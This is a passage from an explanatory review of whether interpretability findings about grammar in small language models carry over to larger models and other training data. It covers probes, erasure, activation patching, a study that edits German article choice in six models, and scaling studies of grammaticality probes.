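# Whether interpretability findings about grammar in small language models extend to larger models and other training data

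## What does it mean for a language model to encode grammar?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Its developer trains it on a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it calculates those probabilities, until it predicts hidden or upcoming words well. No one labels the nouns as singular or plural or supplies the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, yet a good model gives "are" a much higher probability than "is" after "The keys on the cabinet".

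Interpretability researchers look inside such models for whatever produces this behaviour. Most of their work on grammar uses models of at most a few billion parameters. The models in everyday use are larger and learned from different text, and it isn't obvious which results also hold for them. This is hard to determine partly because "the model encodes grammar" can mean several quite different things, and researchers use different tools to establish them.

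### From "keys" to "are"

Subject-verb agreement is a popular test case because a wrong rule works so often. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) illustrates this with a sentence nearly identical to the cabinet sentence. The verb has to match "keys", the head of the subject, even though the singular noun "cabinet", which linguists call an agreement attractor, comes right before the verb. The rule "agree with the nearest noun" fails whenever the last noun before the verb is an attractor, but such sentences are rare. On Wikipedia text, a network that received only the nouns of each sentence, in order, still got the verb's number right about 95 percent of the time. A high score on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence that a model encodes grammar, and a serious test needs sentences with attractors.

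Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; take the five words "The keys on the cabinet" as one token each. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the five vectors. The running vector at each position is the residual stream, a notion central to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each layer adds to this vector and does not overwrite it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, the vector after layer $\ell$ is

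$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

The attention term is the sum of the outputs of several attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over the positions it can draw on and outputs a weighted mixture of the information at those positions. The other term comes from a small network, the MLP, which transforms each position separately.

In the cabinet sentence, a causal model, which predicts the next token, computes the probability of "are" from the vector at "cabinet", the last position. Only attention heads can carry the information that "keys" is plural from the second position to the fifth. A masked model such as BERT, which Google released in 2018, has a placeholder where the verb should be and uses the words on both sides to predict it, so the information has to reach the placeholder instead.

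### Behaviour and minimal pairs

The easiest evidence to collect is a model's preference between two nearly identical sentences, only one of them grammatical, such as "The keys on the cabinet are old" and "The keys on the cabinet is old". *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) is the standard English collection of such minimal pairs. It has 67 datasets of 1,000 pairs each, in 12 categories that range from agreement to where words like "ever" can appear. The sentences were generated from templates, and the two in each pair are matched in length and almost all their words, so that little besides grammar could affect the model's preference.

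A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher total probability than the ungrammatical one. For a causal model, the log of that probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. Masked models don't provide this total directly, so researchers hide each token in turn and add up the log-probabilities of the hidden tokens.

Majority votes of human judges matched the intended answers 96.4 percent of the time, and individual judges did so 88.6 percent of the time. GPT-2, a causal model from OpenAI, scored 81.5 percent. A model built only on counts of word sequences up to five words long scored 61.2 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

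A good score on minimal pairs is evidence that a model distinguishes grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of that type, but it doesn't show how. A model that locates the subject could get the same score as one that has memorised many phrases.

### Probes, and what they miss

To get at the inside, researchers train probes. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input, and predicts some property of the text. To look for number, one runs thousands of sentences through the model, saves the vector at each noun from one layer, labels it singular or plural, and fits

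$$p(\text{singular}) = \sigma(\theta \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the saved vector, $\theta$ and $b$ are the probe's weights, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe does well on new sentences, grammatical number is decodable from that layer. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri et al., 2022) found that the grammatical number of nouns and verbs is almost perfectly decodable at every layer of BERT.

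A probe's accuracy can overstate what the model encodes, because the probe may have learned the labels itself, for example by memorising that "keys" goes with "plural". Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking for this by giving every word a random label, the same one each time it occurs, and training the same kind of probe on those labels. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

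They tried this with parts of speech in ELMo, an older, non-transformer model. A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, for a selectivity of 4.5. Because the more complex probe could learn most of the random labels too, its accuracy on the real ones is poor evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a ranking. ELMo's first layer was 0.6 points higher than its second in accuracy but 5.4 points lower in selectivity. The same problem arises when comparing probes on a small and a large model, and the larger model's longer vectors give its probe more weights to fit.

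*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models with more decodable grammar behave more grammatically, in 32 open models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used probes to recover which word depends on which, including the link between "keys" and "are" in a sentence like the cabinet one. The probes' accuracy did not predict a model's BLiMP accuracy, either overall or on subject-verb agreement. On some of the hardest datasets, the paper also checked, for each pair, whether the probe had found the crucial link. The probe and the model succeeded or failed together only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

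A probe can decode a property that the model doesn't use, because a vector of several hundred numbers retains a great deal about its input, including information that no later layer uses. Lasri and colleagues call an encoding functional if the model relies on it and spurious if only the probe does. A model can't use a property that is absent from its activations, so decodability is necessary for use but not sufficient.

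### Changing the activations

Testing whether a model uses a property requires interfering with that property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased properties from BERT's last layer and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, removed the directions the probe relied on from every vector, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

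Probes could decode where phrases begin and end, but BERT apparently did not use this information to predict words. The probes were 85 percent accurate for beginnings and 83 percent for ends, while always guessing the most common label would have been about 59 percent accurate. Erasing either kind of information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at 94 percent. Accuracy was that high because the input included the word being predicted. When that word was hidden, the two erasures lowered accuracy only from 57.7 percent to 56.9 and 56.2 percent. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used the information. Barez and colleagues caution more generally that a model may hold a second copy of what researchers erase.

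Erasure can also make a property look more important than it is, by removing too much. When Elazar's team removed fine-grained parts of speech, such as "plural noun", by taking out 585 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, accuracy fell from 94 to 12 percent. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that most of this drop came from removing other information too. With two more precise methods, which removed 45 directions, accuracy fell to 65 and 71 percent, while removing 45 random directions had almost no effect. So BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the first result suggested. The paper did not retest the result on phrases, but the correction probably doesn't threaten it, since removing too much exaggerates a property's importance.

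For agreement, the answer is fairly clear, at least in BERT. When Lasri and colleagues erased number, the model got worse at choosing the verb form. They also found that BERT encodes the number of nouns and the number of verbs in separate parts of the vector. The information passes from noun to verb between layers 3 and 8, mostly through other tokens. In the cabinet sentence, some of the information that "keys" is plural would pass to a word such as "on" before it reached the verb. They used the older, cruder erasure method, so the size of the effect should be treated with some caution.

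Activation patching is a gentler intervention that swaps information instead of erasing it. Researchers run "The key on the cabinet" and "The keys on the cabinet" through the model, then copy some of the activations from the plural run into the singular one. If the model's preferred verb changes from "is" to "are", the copied activations carry information about grammatical number in a form the model uses. Researchers can also intervene on single neurons, as Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021) did in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*.

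*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles and found that only 19 percent used interventions. BERT and its variants supplied 58 percent of the results.

### Circuits and features

An intervention usually tests one piece of a mechanism, while a circuit is a proposed description of the whole mechanism as a small set of connected components that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Researchers pick a task and a dataset, treat the model as a graph of heads and MLPs, and use patching or a faster approximation to find the components that matter. They then work out what each component does. For agreement, the result might be a head that copies grammatical number from "keys" to the last position and an MLP that uses it to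 raise the probability of "are".

Three tests follow:

- **Faithfulness:** how closely the circuit matches the full model's behaviour.
- **Minimality:** whether the circuit contains parts it could do without.
- **Completeness:** whether anything outside the circuit also matters.

Passing faithfulness tests is not conclusive. According to Sharkey and colleagues, a circuit can match the model well on average but badly on individual sentences, and its faithfulness score depends on how researchers intervene on the model.

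Heads and neurons also make awkward units, because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that gets around this by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i$$

Most of the strengths $\alpha_i$ are zero for any given input. Each $\phi_i$ is a direction in the vector space and a candidate feature. One might be active on plural nouns, for example, and researchers can find it without deciding in advance to look for plurals. But Barez and colleagues warn that many features found this way may play no causal role. A feature that is active on "keys" is only about as strong evidence as a probe result until someone shows that suppressing it lowers the probability of "are".

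### Four ways for a finding to extend

The question of whether a finding about grammatical agreement in a 12-layer model extends to a 36-layer model has four possible meanings.

| What extends | In the cabinet sentence | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The larger model also gives "are" a higher probability than "is" | Minimal pairs with attractors |
| Decodability | A probe can also recover "plural" from the larger model's vectors | Probes with control labels |
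| Algorithm | The larger model also identifies the subject and passes its number to the place where it predicts the verb | Interventions in both models |
| Place and number of components | A similar number of heads does this, at a similar depth | Circuits or features in both models |

A finding can extend in one row of the table and fail in the next. The nouns-only network on Wikipedia text shows that a model can get much of the behaviour right without the right algorithm. Phrase boundaries can be decoded from BERT, but there is little sign that its last layer uses them. A larger model might also run the same algorithm but spread the copying over ten heads instead of one.

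Barez and colleagues make a related distinction between weak universality, where separately trained models learn the same algorithms, and strong universality, where their internal representations also converge. They find better support for weak universality. How much this distinction matters depends on the purpose. Minimal pairs are enough to test whether a model handles agreement, but someone who plans to monitor or edit a particular head needs that head to have a counterpart in the other model.

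### Why researchers start with small models

Models differ in size, training mixture (the proportions of languages, code, web text and other sources they learn from) and training objective (whether they predict next tokens or hidden ones). Two off-the-shelf models often differ in all three.

Researchers nonetheless have good reasons to begin with small open models. Patching requires running the model again for each component tested, and large models have far more components, so testing them takes more compute. Nobody outside the company can read or change the activations of a model that is available only through a chat window. Researchers also need to know the training text to tell whether a model learned a pattern or was trained on the sentence itself. Sharkey and colleagues compare the ideal research model to the fruit fly in genetics. It would be cheap, open, trained on public data by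 a repeatable process, and available in several copies with different random starting points. They also warn that work confined to small models may produce methods that fail on the systems people care about.

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built *Pythia*, a family of causal models in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so that researchers can follow a property across sizes and through training. They trained all the models on the same English corpus in the same order and published 154 checkpoints of each.

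Even in a family as controlled as Pythia, model size has several dimensions, and they don't always increase together. The smallest model has 6 layers with 8 heads each (48 heads in total), and the largest has 36 layers with 40 heads each (1,440 in total). But the model with 1 billion parameters has fewer layers and heads than the one with 410 million (16 layers of 8 heads, against 24 layers of 16), and much longer vectors. There is no obvious way to translate a claim such as "number moves between layers 3 and 8" from one of these models to another, so researchers have to choose a translation before they can test the claim.

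## What did the study of German articles find in models of up to three billion parameters?

German has six words for the singular "the", and the right one depends on the noun's gender and its case, which marks its role in the sentence. In *Understanding or Memorizing?*, Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026) tested whether six language models, with 109 million to 3.2 billion parameters, choose among these words by a grammatical rule or from memorised associations. They concluded that all six rely at least partly on memorised associations. The largest model seemed to do so less, which readers could easily take for a scaling trend. The strength of the evidence for both findings depends on the details of the method.

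### One word in several cells

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |

The nominative marks the subject, the accusative the direct object, the dative the indirect object (and the object of certain verbs), and the genitive possession. Each combination of gender and case is a cell, so six forms cover 12 cells. *Der* covers three: masculine nominative in *Der Hund schläft* ("The dog is sleeping"), feminine dative in *Ich helfe der Frau* ("I'm helping the woman") and feminine genitive in *das Auto der Frau* ("the woman's car"). This overlap, which linguists call syncretism, is useful here because it separates the word from the grammar behind it. Masculine nominative and feminine dative take the same article even though they share neither gender nor case.

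Under the rule hypothesis, a model represents that *Hund* is masculine and is the subject, and these two facts determine the article. Under the memorisation hypothesis, the model has learned which articles tend to go with which surrounding words and doesn't use gender or case. Some memorising is unavoidable under either hypothesis, because the gender of most German nouns is arbitrary and a learner has to learn it noun by noun.

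*GRUFF* (2026) tested whether models match German pronouns to the gender of a noun. Agreement was near-perfect for traditional pronouns, with similar scores across architectures and mixes of training languages. It was near zero for new gender-neutral pronouns such as *xier* unless the prompt already contained one. As with minimal pairs, accuracy alone doesn't show whether models memorised pairings or learned a rule, because a rule whose list of forms lacks *xier* would produce the same result as memorised pairings.

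### From a wrong article to a change in the weights

Drechsel and colleagues therefore changed the models' parameters and looked at where the articles changed. They used the "gradient encoder decoder" method, which Drechsel and Herbold introduced in *GRADIEND* (2025) to study social biases.

The researchers took sentences from German Wikipedia, used an automatic parser to label the gender and case of the articles in them, and sorted the sentences into 12 datasets, one for each combination of gender and case. In a manual check of 20 sentences per dataset, the parser had labelled about 83 percent correctly.

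Take *Der Hund schläft* with the article hidden. A gradient lists, for every parameter, how much the model's error would grow if that parameter increased slightly. The error here is the negative log of the probability that the model gives to a chosen target word. With the correct article *der* as the target, this yields the factual gradient $\nabla^F$. With *die* as the target, it yields the alternative gradient $\nabla^A$. The difference between them is

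$$\nabla^\Delta = \nabla^F - \nabla^A$$

Adding a small multiple of $\nabla^\Delta$ to the parameters increases the error on *der* relative to the error on *die*, so *die* becomes more likely relative to *der* in this sentence.

A gradient from a single sentence also reflects everything else about that sentence. GRADIEND looks for what thousands of such gradients have in common by forcing them through a single number, $h$:

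$$h = \tanh(w_e \cdot \nabla^A + b_e), \qquad \nabla^\Delta \approx h\, w_d + b_d$$

The left-hand formula is the encoder, which compresses the alternative gradient to a value between −1 and 1. The right-hand formula is the decoder, which estimates the gradient difference from that value. The vectors $w_e$, $w_d$ and $b_d$ each have one entry for every model parameter that GRADIEND covers, and training adjusts them to minimize the squared error of that estimate. The original method used the factual gradient as input. Drechsel and colleagues switched to the alternative gradient because the models often gave the correct article such a high probability that the factual gradient was close to zero.

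To learn the change between *der* and *die* in the nominative, GRADIEND trains on masculine sentences with *die* as the wrong target and feminine sentences with *der* as the wrong target. It also trains on sentences from the other ten cells, using the correct article as both targets, so the difference to reconstruct is zero. If this works, $h$ ends up near 1 for one swap, near −1 for the opposite swap and near 0 for everything else. The study did this for 19 pairs of cells that differ in gender or case but not both.

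The last step is to edit the model. The researchers set $h$ to 1 or −1, depending on the direction they want, and add the decoded vector to the model's parameters $W$:

$$\widetilde{W} = W + \alpha\,(h\, w_d + b_d)$$

A large enough $\alpha$ would change the articles just by damaging the model. The researchers therefore tried a range of values and kept only those at which the model retained 99 percent of its language-modelling performance on German sentences without articles. From these, they chose the value that made the new article most likely in the target cell.

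The sentences from the other ten cells only train the encoder to output a value near zero for gradients from those cells. They don't limit the finished edit's effect on those cells, because no training step checks the edited model's predictions.

### Following *der* to *die* through the grid

Suppose the edit pushes the masculine nominative from *der* towards *die*, as if *Hund* were feminine. Drechsel and colleagues distinguish three patterns that could appear in the rest of the grid.

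| Pattern | What else changes |
|---|---|
| Local rule | Nothing |
| General rule | Masculine nouns take feminine articles in the other cases too: *den* becomes *die*, while *dem* and *des* become *der* |
| Spillover | *der* also becomes *die* in the feminine dative and genitive |

Grammar does not explain the spillover, because the nouns in those two cells are already feminine and their case has not changed. A shift towards the feminine therefore gives no reason to replace *der*.

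The next table lists the six models by size. The correlations between $h$ and its intended values of 1, −1 and 0 are multiplied by 100, and the ranges cover all 19 pairs of cells. The last three columns give the rise in the probability of *die*, in percentage points, after the nominative edit just described.

| Model | Parameters | Training | Correlation | Masculine nominative (target) | Feminine dative | Feminine genitive |
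|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GermanBERT | 109M | German, masked | 90.7–98.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| GermanGPT-2 | 124M | German, causal | 51.0–71.1 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| EuroBERT | 212M | Multilingual, masked | 50.6–72.9 | 7.36 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| GBERT | 336M | German, masked | 95.3–98.6 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| ModernGBERT | 1.06B | German, masked | 81.3–95.0 | 10.67 | 7.28 | 3.09 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 3.21B | Multilingual, causal | 50.5–67.0 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

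GRADIEND separated the swaps cleanly in the three German masked models and much less cleanly in the others. In the masked models, the encoder also tended to give the same sign to *der*–*die* swaps from other cells, even though it had never trained on them as swaps.

The probability of *die* rose in both feminine cells in all six models. All of these increases are statistically significant, including those that round to zero, but most are tiny. Drechsel and colleagues attribute their small size to the strict performance limit. In GermanBERT and GBERT, the same edit had no significant effect on sentences without articles, and scores on a German benchmark of 29 tasks hardly changed, so general damage to the models is unlikely to explain the changes in article probabilities. Rows are hard to compare with one another because the strength of the edit varied between models, but comparisons within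 a row are safer.

Besides the spillover, many changes across the full grid matched the general rule. When the researchers ran the nominative edit in the opposite direction, from *die* to *der*, the probability of *des* rose in the masculine genitive, as it should if the model shifts towards the masculine. But it also rose in the neuter genitive, which takes *des* too. Drechsel and colleagues describe the overall result as a mixture of structured generalisation and effects tied to the article itself.

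### Which weights the edits share

They also compared the edits directly. For each edit, they listed the 1,000 parameters it changes most, which are those with the largest entries in $w_d$, and counted how many parameters the lists for two different edits shared. If the models handled each cell separately, edits for the same two words in different cells would share few of these parameters.

The edits shared many parameters. Averaged over the six models, the largest overlap between any two edits for the same pair of articles ranged from 75.1 percent for *das* and *des* to 89.9 percent for *der* and *dem*. The average was 38.9 percent in a control group of edits between four cells that all take different articles (feminine and neuter, in the accusative and dative). Even that is far above chance, because two random lists of 1,000 out of 109 million parameters would almost never share an entry.

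In *The GRADIEND Python Package*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) found the same tendency in a multilingual version of BERT, where edits between the same two German articles overlapped more than others. They ran a related comparison of encodings on Qwen-2.5, a causal model with 0.5 billion parameters. They had no null controls, so they treat the patterns in these comparisons as hypotheses. The follow-up makes it less likely that the overlap is peculiar to the original six models, but it doesn't extend the range of model sizes tested.

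### Does spillover mean memorisation?

Drechsel and colleagues take the spillover and the shared weights as evidence against a strictly rule-based encoding. But a model could follow the rule perfectly and still show both, because whatever it computes earlier, it may well use the same weights at the end to produce *der* in all three cells.

This can be worked out for the final step. Let $r$ be the vector from which a model scores candidates for the hidden word, and let each article have an output vector $e$, so that the score of *der* is $e_{der} \cdot r$. For these output vectors, the gradient difference between *der* and *die* is very simple:

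$$\nabla^\Delta_{e_{der}} = -r, \qquad \nabla^\Delta_{e_{die}} = +r$$

Gender and case appear nowhere except through $r$. Now apply this difference with strength $\alpha$ and look at a feminine dative sentence, whose vector is $r'$. The score of *die* relative to *der* changes by

$$2\alpha\,(r \cdot r')$$

This is positive whenever the two vectors point in broadly similar directions, which they probably do because both have to give *der* a high score. Even a model that correctly identified the gender and case in both sentences would therefore show spillover.

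GRADIEND may well act on these weights. In the original method, Drechsel and Herbold left out the prediction head but included the word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the input. BERT uses the same embeddings to score words at the output. The embeddings of *der* and *die* in GermanBERT contain 1,536 numbers in total, so if the German study also included embeddings, these two alone could fill a list of 1,000 weights. That can't be the whole explanation, since the overlap is just as high in LLaMA, where a separate classifier scored the articles. But later layers could also hold weights that serve a particular article regardless of why it is chosen. Repeating the comparison without the weights closest to the output would show how much of the overlap remains in the part of the model that determines gender and case.

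Memorisation doesn't obviously predict shared weights either. A model that had stored "*der* before *Hund*" and "*der* after *helfe*" as unrelated facts could keep them in different places, so that editing one needn't affect the other. The results are evidence against a model with separate machinery for each cell, but neither hypothesis requires or rules out such a model.

The edits only partly followed the general rule, which does favour Drechsel and colleagues' reading. If a model had one adjustable representation of gender, changing it would be an efficient way to turn *der* into *die*, and masculine nouns should then have become feminine in every case. But GRADIEND finds a single direction that fits the gradients, and this direction need not change the representation of gender, since changing the output words directly would also turn *der* into *die*. Drechsel and colleagues note that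 the method could miss a rule that is more distributed or depends more on context.

New words are a more direct test, because a model can't have memorised which forms go with them. Sukumaran, Houghton and Kazanina (2024), in *Investigating grammatical abstraction in language models*, tried this in French with a 12-layer causal transformer and an older type of network, both trained on 80 million words. They made up nouns by averaging the embeddings of a masculine and a feminine noun with similar meanings, such as *bracelet* and *bague* ("ring"). They then gave the model one to ten sentences in which the new noun followed *le* or *la*, and updated only the embeddings.

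After one or two sentences containing a new noun, the models mostly chose the matching form of an adjective, such as *vert* or *verte* ("green"), although they had never seen the noun with an adjective. They did better on masculine nouns than on feminine ones, even after ten examples. A memorised link between the noun and *la* isn't enough to produce *verte*. Something has to connect *la* with *verte*, and an abstract gender category would do so. However, the transformer also changed its embedding of *le* when *le* was not in the examples. Sukumaran and colleagues suggest that it may learn gender partly by adjusting the embeddings of related gendered words, not only as a property of the noun.

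*How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) applied a similar idea to "a" and "an" in three models. The experiment used tokens that never appear in training and varied only the part of their embeddings that encodes whether a word starts with a vowel sound. This strongly shifted the models' choice between "a" and "an", so models can choose an article from a general property of a word that did not appear in their training data. These experiments did not test whether models do the same with German gender and case, which have to be combined.

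### Does the largest model memorise less?

Drechsel and colleagues' "tentative size trend" rests mainly on two cases, the feminine dative and the feminine genitive. When they applied the nominative edit from *die* to *der*, the probability of *der* rose in both cases in five models. This contradicts the general rule, since a shift towards the masculine should favour *dem* in the dative and *des* in the genitive. LLaMA was the only model without this rise, and Drechsel and colleagues suggest that larger models may memorise less.

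The same edit in the other direction gave different results. In LLaMA, the probability of *die* rose by 0.03 points in the target cell and by 0.02 in the feminine dative, so the spillover was about two-thirds as large as the intended effect. From the smallest model to the largest, the spillover was about 25, 81, 7, 15, 68 and 67 percent of the intended effect. These percentages are rough because some of the underlying numbers are so small, but there is no sign of a decline with size. The three German masked models are the most comparable with one another, and the largest of them has the most spillover.

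Drechsel and colleagues trained another of LLaMA's edits to turn *der* into *die* in the feminine genitive. The edit raised the probability of *die* by less than 0.005 points there, but by 0.04 points in the masculine nominative.

The edits had little effect on LLaMA. The nominative edit shifted the target cell by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 on sentences without articles. If an edit barely affects its own target, its failure to affect another cell is weak evidence about how the model encodes grammar.

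LLaMA and GermanGPT-2 pose a further problem because they are causal models, which predict an article before reaching its noun and so can't use the noun's gender in the way a masked model can. To get around this, Drechsel and colleagues hid the article, averaged the model's final vectors at the next few positions (three for GermanGPT-2, five for LLaMA), and trained a small classifier to pick one of the six articles from the average. They kept the model fixed and describe the classifier's performance as "not too great". The classifier is in effect a probe, so for these two models the study measured which parameters affect a probe's prediction of a missing article. These may differ from the parameters that affect which article the model produces when generating German text.

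This setup probably contributed to LLaMA's low correlations. In the original GRADIEND paper, Drechsel and Herbold used LLaMA's ordinary next-token predictions to study "he" and "she" in English. With neutral words included, the correlation was 98.3 for the same 3-billion-parameter LLaMA and 71.3 for the smaller BERT model, the reverse of the ranking in German. The English task was easier and in a different language, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the classifier, but it does show that GRADIEND can work well on a model of LLaMA's size.

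The control overlaps also vary with how cleanly GRADIEND separated the swaps, and have little to do with model size. They were 27 or 28 percent in all three German masked models, which differ almost tenfold in size. LLaMA's overlap was 48 percent, close to EuroBERT's 51 and GermanGPT-2's 52, although those two models are 15 and 26 times smaller. Perhaps edits from a poor separation all resemble each other, whatever articles they are for. LLaMA differs from GermanBERT in size, training languages, training objective and classifier, and any of these could account for a difference between them.

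Drechsel and colleagues write in their limitations section that "scaling trends cannot be confidently concluded from our setup". They add that all six models nevertheless gave results consistent with memorisation, "indicating that this is a general pattern". The two statements are compatible, since a pattern can hold across the range of models tested without holding outside it. The six models vary a good deal in architecture and training, which makes it more credible that edits for the same articles share weights in most models of this size. This variety adds little support for the memorisation hypothesis, because the results from all six models are consistent with both hypotheses.

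They also argue that models that don't learn such a small and regular system through rules don't learn more complex grammar that way either. This seems doubtful. A table with 12 cells and six forms is about as easy to memorise as any part of grammar, so a model gains little from learning a rule. Verb endings and adjective agreement involve far more combinations, many of which will never appear in a model's training data, so a rule would help much more.

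## Is grammar easier to read from the inside of larger models?

The size trend in the German study came from six models that also differed in many other ways. Two studies with 25 models each give better evidence about the effect of size. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, found that probes distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences much more reliably in larger models. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that probes can read a word's inflection, such as plural or past tense, about equally well from models with 110 million and 8 billion parameters. Both findings are probably correct, despite their apparent disagreement. A model gets most of the information about inflection from the word itself, but it has to relate several words to one another to judge whether a sentence is grammatical.

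### Behaviour levels off early

Graichen and colleagues collected results on BLiMP, a behavioural test of grammar, from 25 papers. The models averaged 72 percent, and larger models and those trained on more text generally scored higher. Models that did well in one category of grammar also tended to do well in the others, so the differences between models seem to reflect a general ability.

The evidence for an effect of model size is weaker than the evidence for an effect of training text. The regression on 134 average scores includes the amount of text and whether the model is masked or causal, but not the number of parameters. The size effect appears only as a pattern in a plot, and larger models are usually trained on more text too.

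The regression estimates that scores rise by 0.002 percentage points per billion tokens of training text, or 2 points per trillion. This linear trend can't hold far beyond the models used to fit it. It would give a score of about 104 percent to a causal model trained on 18 trillion tokens, the amount Li and Subramani list for the Qwen2.5 models. In the plot, each tenfold increase in training text adds roughly the same number of points.

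Most of this evidence comes from small models. BERT alone accounts for 30 percent of the results in the review. Among models with more than 1 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, the reviewed papers tested only causal models on BLiMP.

In *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025) tested 23 models in a higher size range, from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to see whether language ability grows with size as fast as factual knowledge does. On a scale from 0 to 1, linguistic competence rose by 0.029 per unit of the natural logarithm of size, or about 2 percentage points per doubling. Factual recall from memory rose by 0.059, or about 4 percentage points per doubling.

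But only a third of the linguistic score comes from BLiMP, and a straight line fitted to all 23 BLiMP scores against model size is flat. The smallest model scored 79.1 percent and the largest 82.9, but Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters scored 78.0, and Qwen2.5 scored 81.8 with 0.5 billion parameters and 72.7 with 3 billion. The slope of 0.029 comes from the other tasks, such as deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences or whether one sentence follows from another. These results are consistent with the review's if BLiMP scores rise mainly among small models with little training text and then level off.

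Models of different sizes can have the same BLiMP accuracy and still differ, because accuracy doesn't depend on how much more probable the grammatical sentence is. If a small model makes "are" twice as likely as "is" in the cabinet sentence and a large one makes it a thousand times as likely, both get the pair right. Once a small model gets all the easy pairs right, a larger one can improve only on the rest, and people disagree about some of those too. Small gains near 100 percent can also matter more than they seem to, since going from 98 to 99 percent halves the errors. Measurements inside the models might therefore reveal differences that accuracy doesn't.

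### A direction for "grammatical"

Li and Kim tested 25 causal models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, from five families: GPT-2, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen3. All 25 scored above chance on BLiMP. For each sentence, the researchers saved each model's last-layer vector at the final punctuation mark, by which point the model has processed the whole sentence. They subtracted the average vector for that punctuation mark so that a probe couldn't benefit from the difference between a full stop and a question mark.

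Their mass-mean probe is about as simple as a probe can be. It takes the average vector of the grammatical sentences, $\mu^1$, and that of the ungrammatical ones, $\mu^0$, and uses the difference as a direction:

$$\theta = \mu^1 - \mu^0, \qquad g(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x)$$

The probe classifies a new sentence with vector $x$ as grammatical if $g(x)$ is above 0.5, that is, when $\theta \cdot x$ is positive. Because it only computes two averages, it is less likely than an ordinary probe to memorise its training sentences.

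In the first experiment, they fitted the probe on 1,600 example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on all 67 BLiMP datasets. They repeated this 100 times with different samples. They counted the probe as successful on a dataset if its accuracy was at least 5 points higher than that of probes fitted on shuffled labels and the difference was significant.

The probe succeeded on 9 of 67 datasets (13.4 percent) in the Pythia model with 14 million parameters, and on 63 of 67 (94.0 percent) in the Qwen3 model with 14 billion. In every other model, it succeeded on at least 27. An accuracy as low as 55 percent can count as success, because shuffled labels give about 50 percent. Even in the five models with the strongest signals, accuracy on English averaged only 66.6 percent.

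A cutoff like this can make a small improvement look large, since raising accuracy from 54 to 56 percent on many datasets would turn many failures into successes. But average accuracy also rose with model size, even when Li and Kim counted only the successful probes, so the cutoff did not create the trend.

The probe can also be tested on BLiMP, where it should score the grammatical sentence in each pair above the ungrammatical one. Its accuracy ranged from 13.4 points below to 6.9 points above that of the models' probabilities. The probe generally did worse than the probabilities in small models and better in large ones, and its advantage had a correlation of 0.79 with the logarithm of model size. A small model can therefore assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences without having a clear direction for grammaticality in its last layer.

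Li and Kim then checked whether the direction is specific to one kind of error. They used 40 BLiMP datasets annotated with the critical word, where a sentence goes wrong, such as "likes" in "These dogs likes to jump". For each model, they fitted a probe on each dataset and tested it on all 40. They did this at the critical word, the word before it and the final punctuation mark. The probes found no signal at the word before, which served as a control because the error had not yet appeared.

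At the final punctuation mark, the success rate ranged from 7.8 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 94.4 percent in Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Model size accounted for 51.5 percent of the variance between models at the critical word and 59.0 percent at the end.

Probes fitted on one grammatical phenomenon often worked on others. Excluding combinations where both datasets covered the same phenomenon lowered the success rate by only about 4 percent at the critical word and 2 percent at the end. Probes were still more accurate within a phenomenon, especially in small and mid-size models. Larger models therefore seem to have a direction that covers many kinds of error, while smaller models seem to have more specific directions. If so, the models differ in how they organise grammatical information as well as in how much of it a probe can find.

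### Grammaticality or probability?

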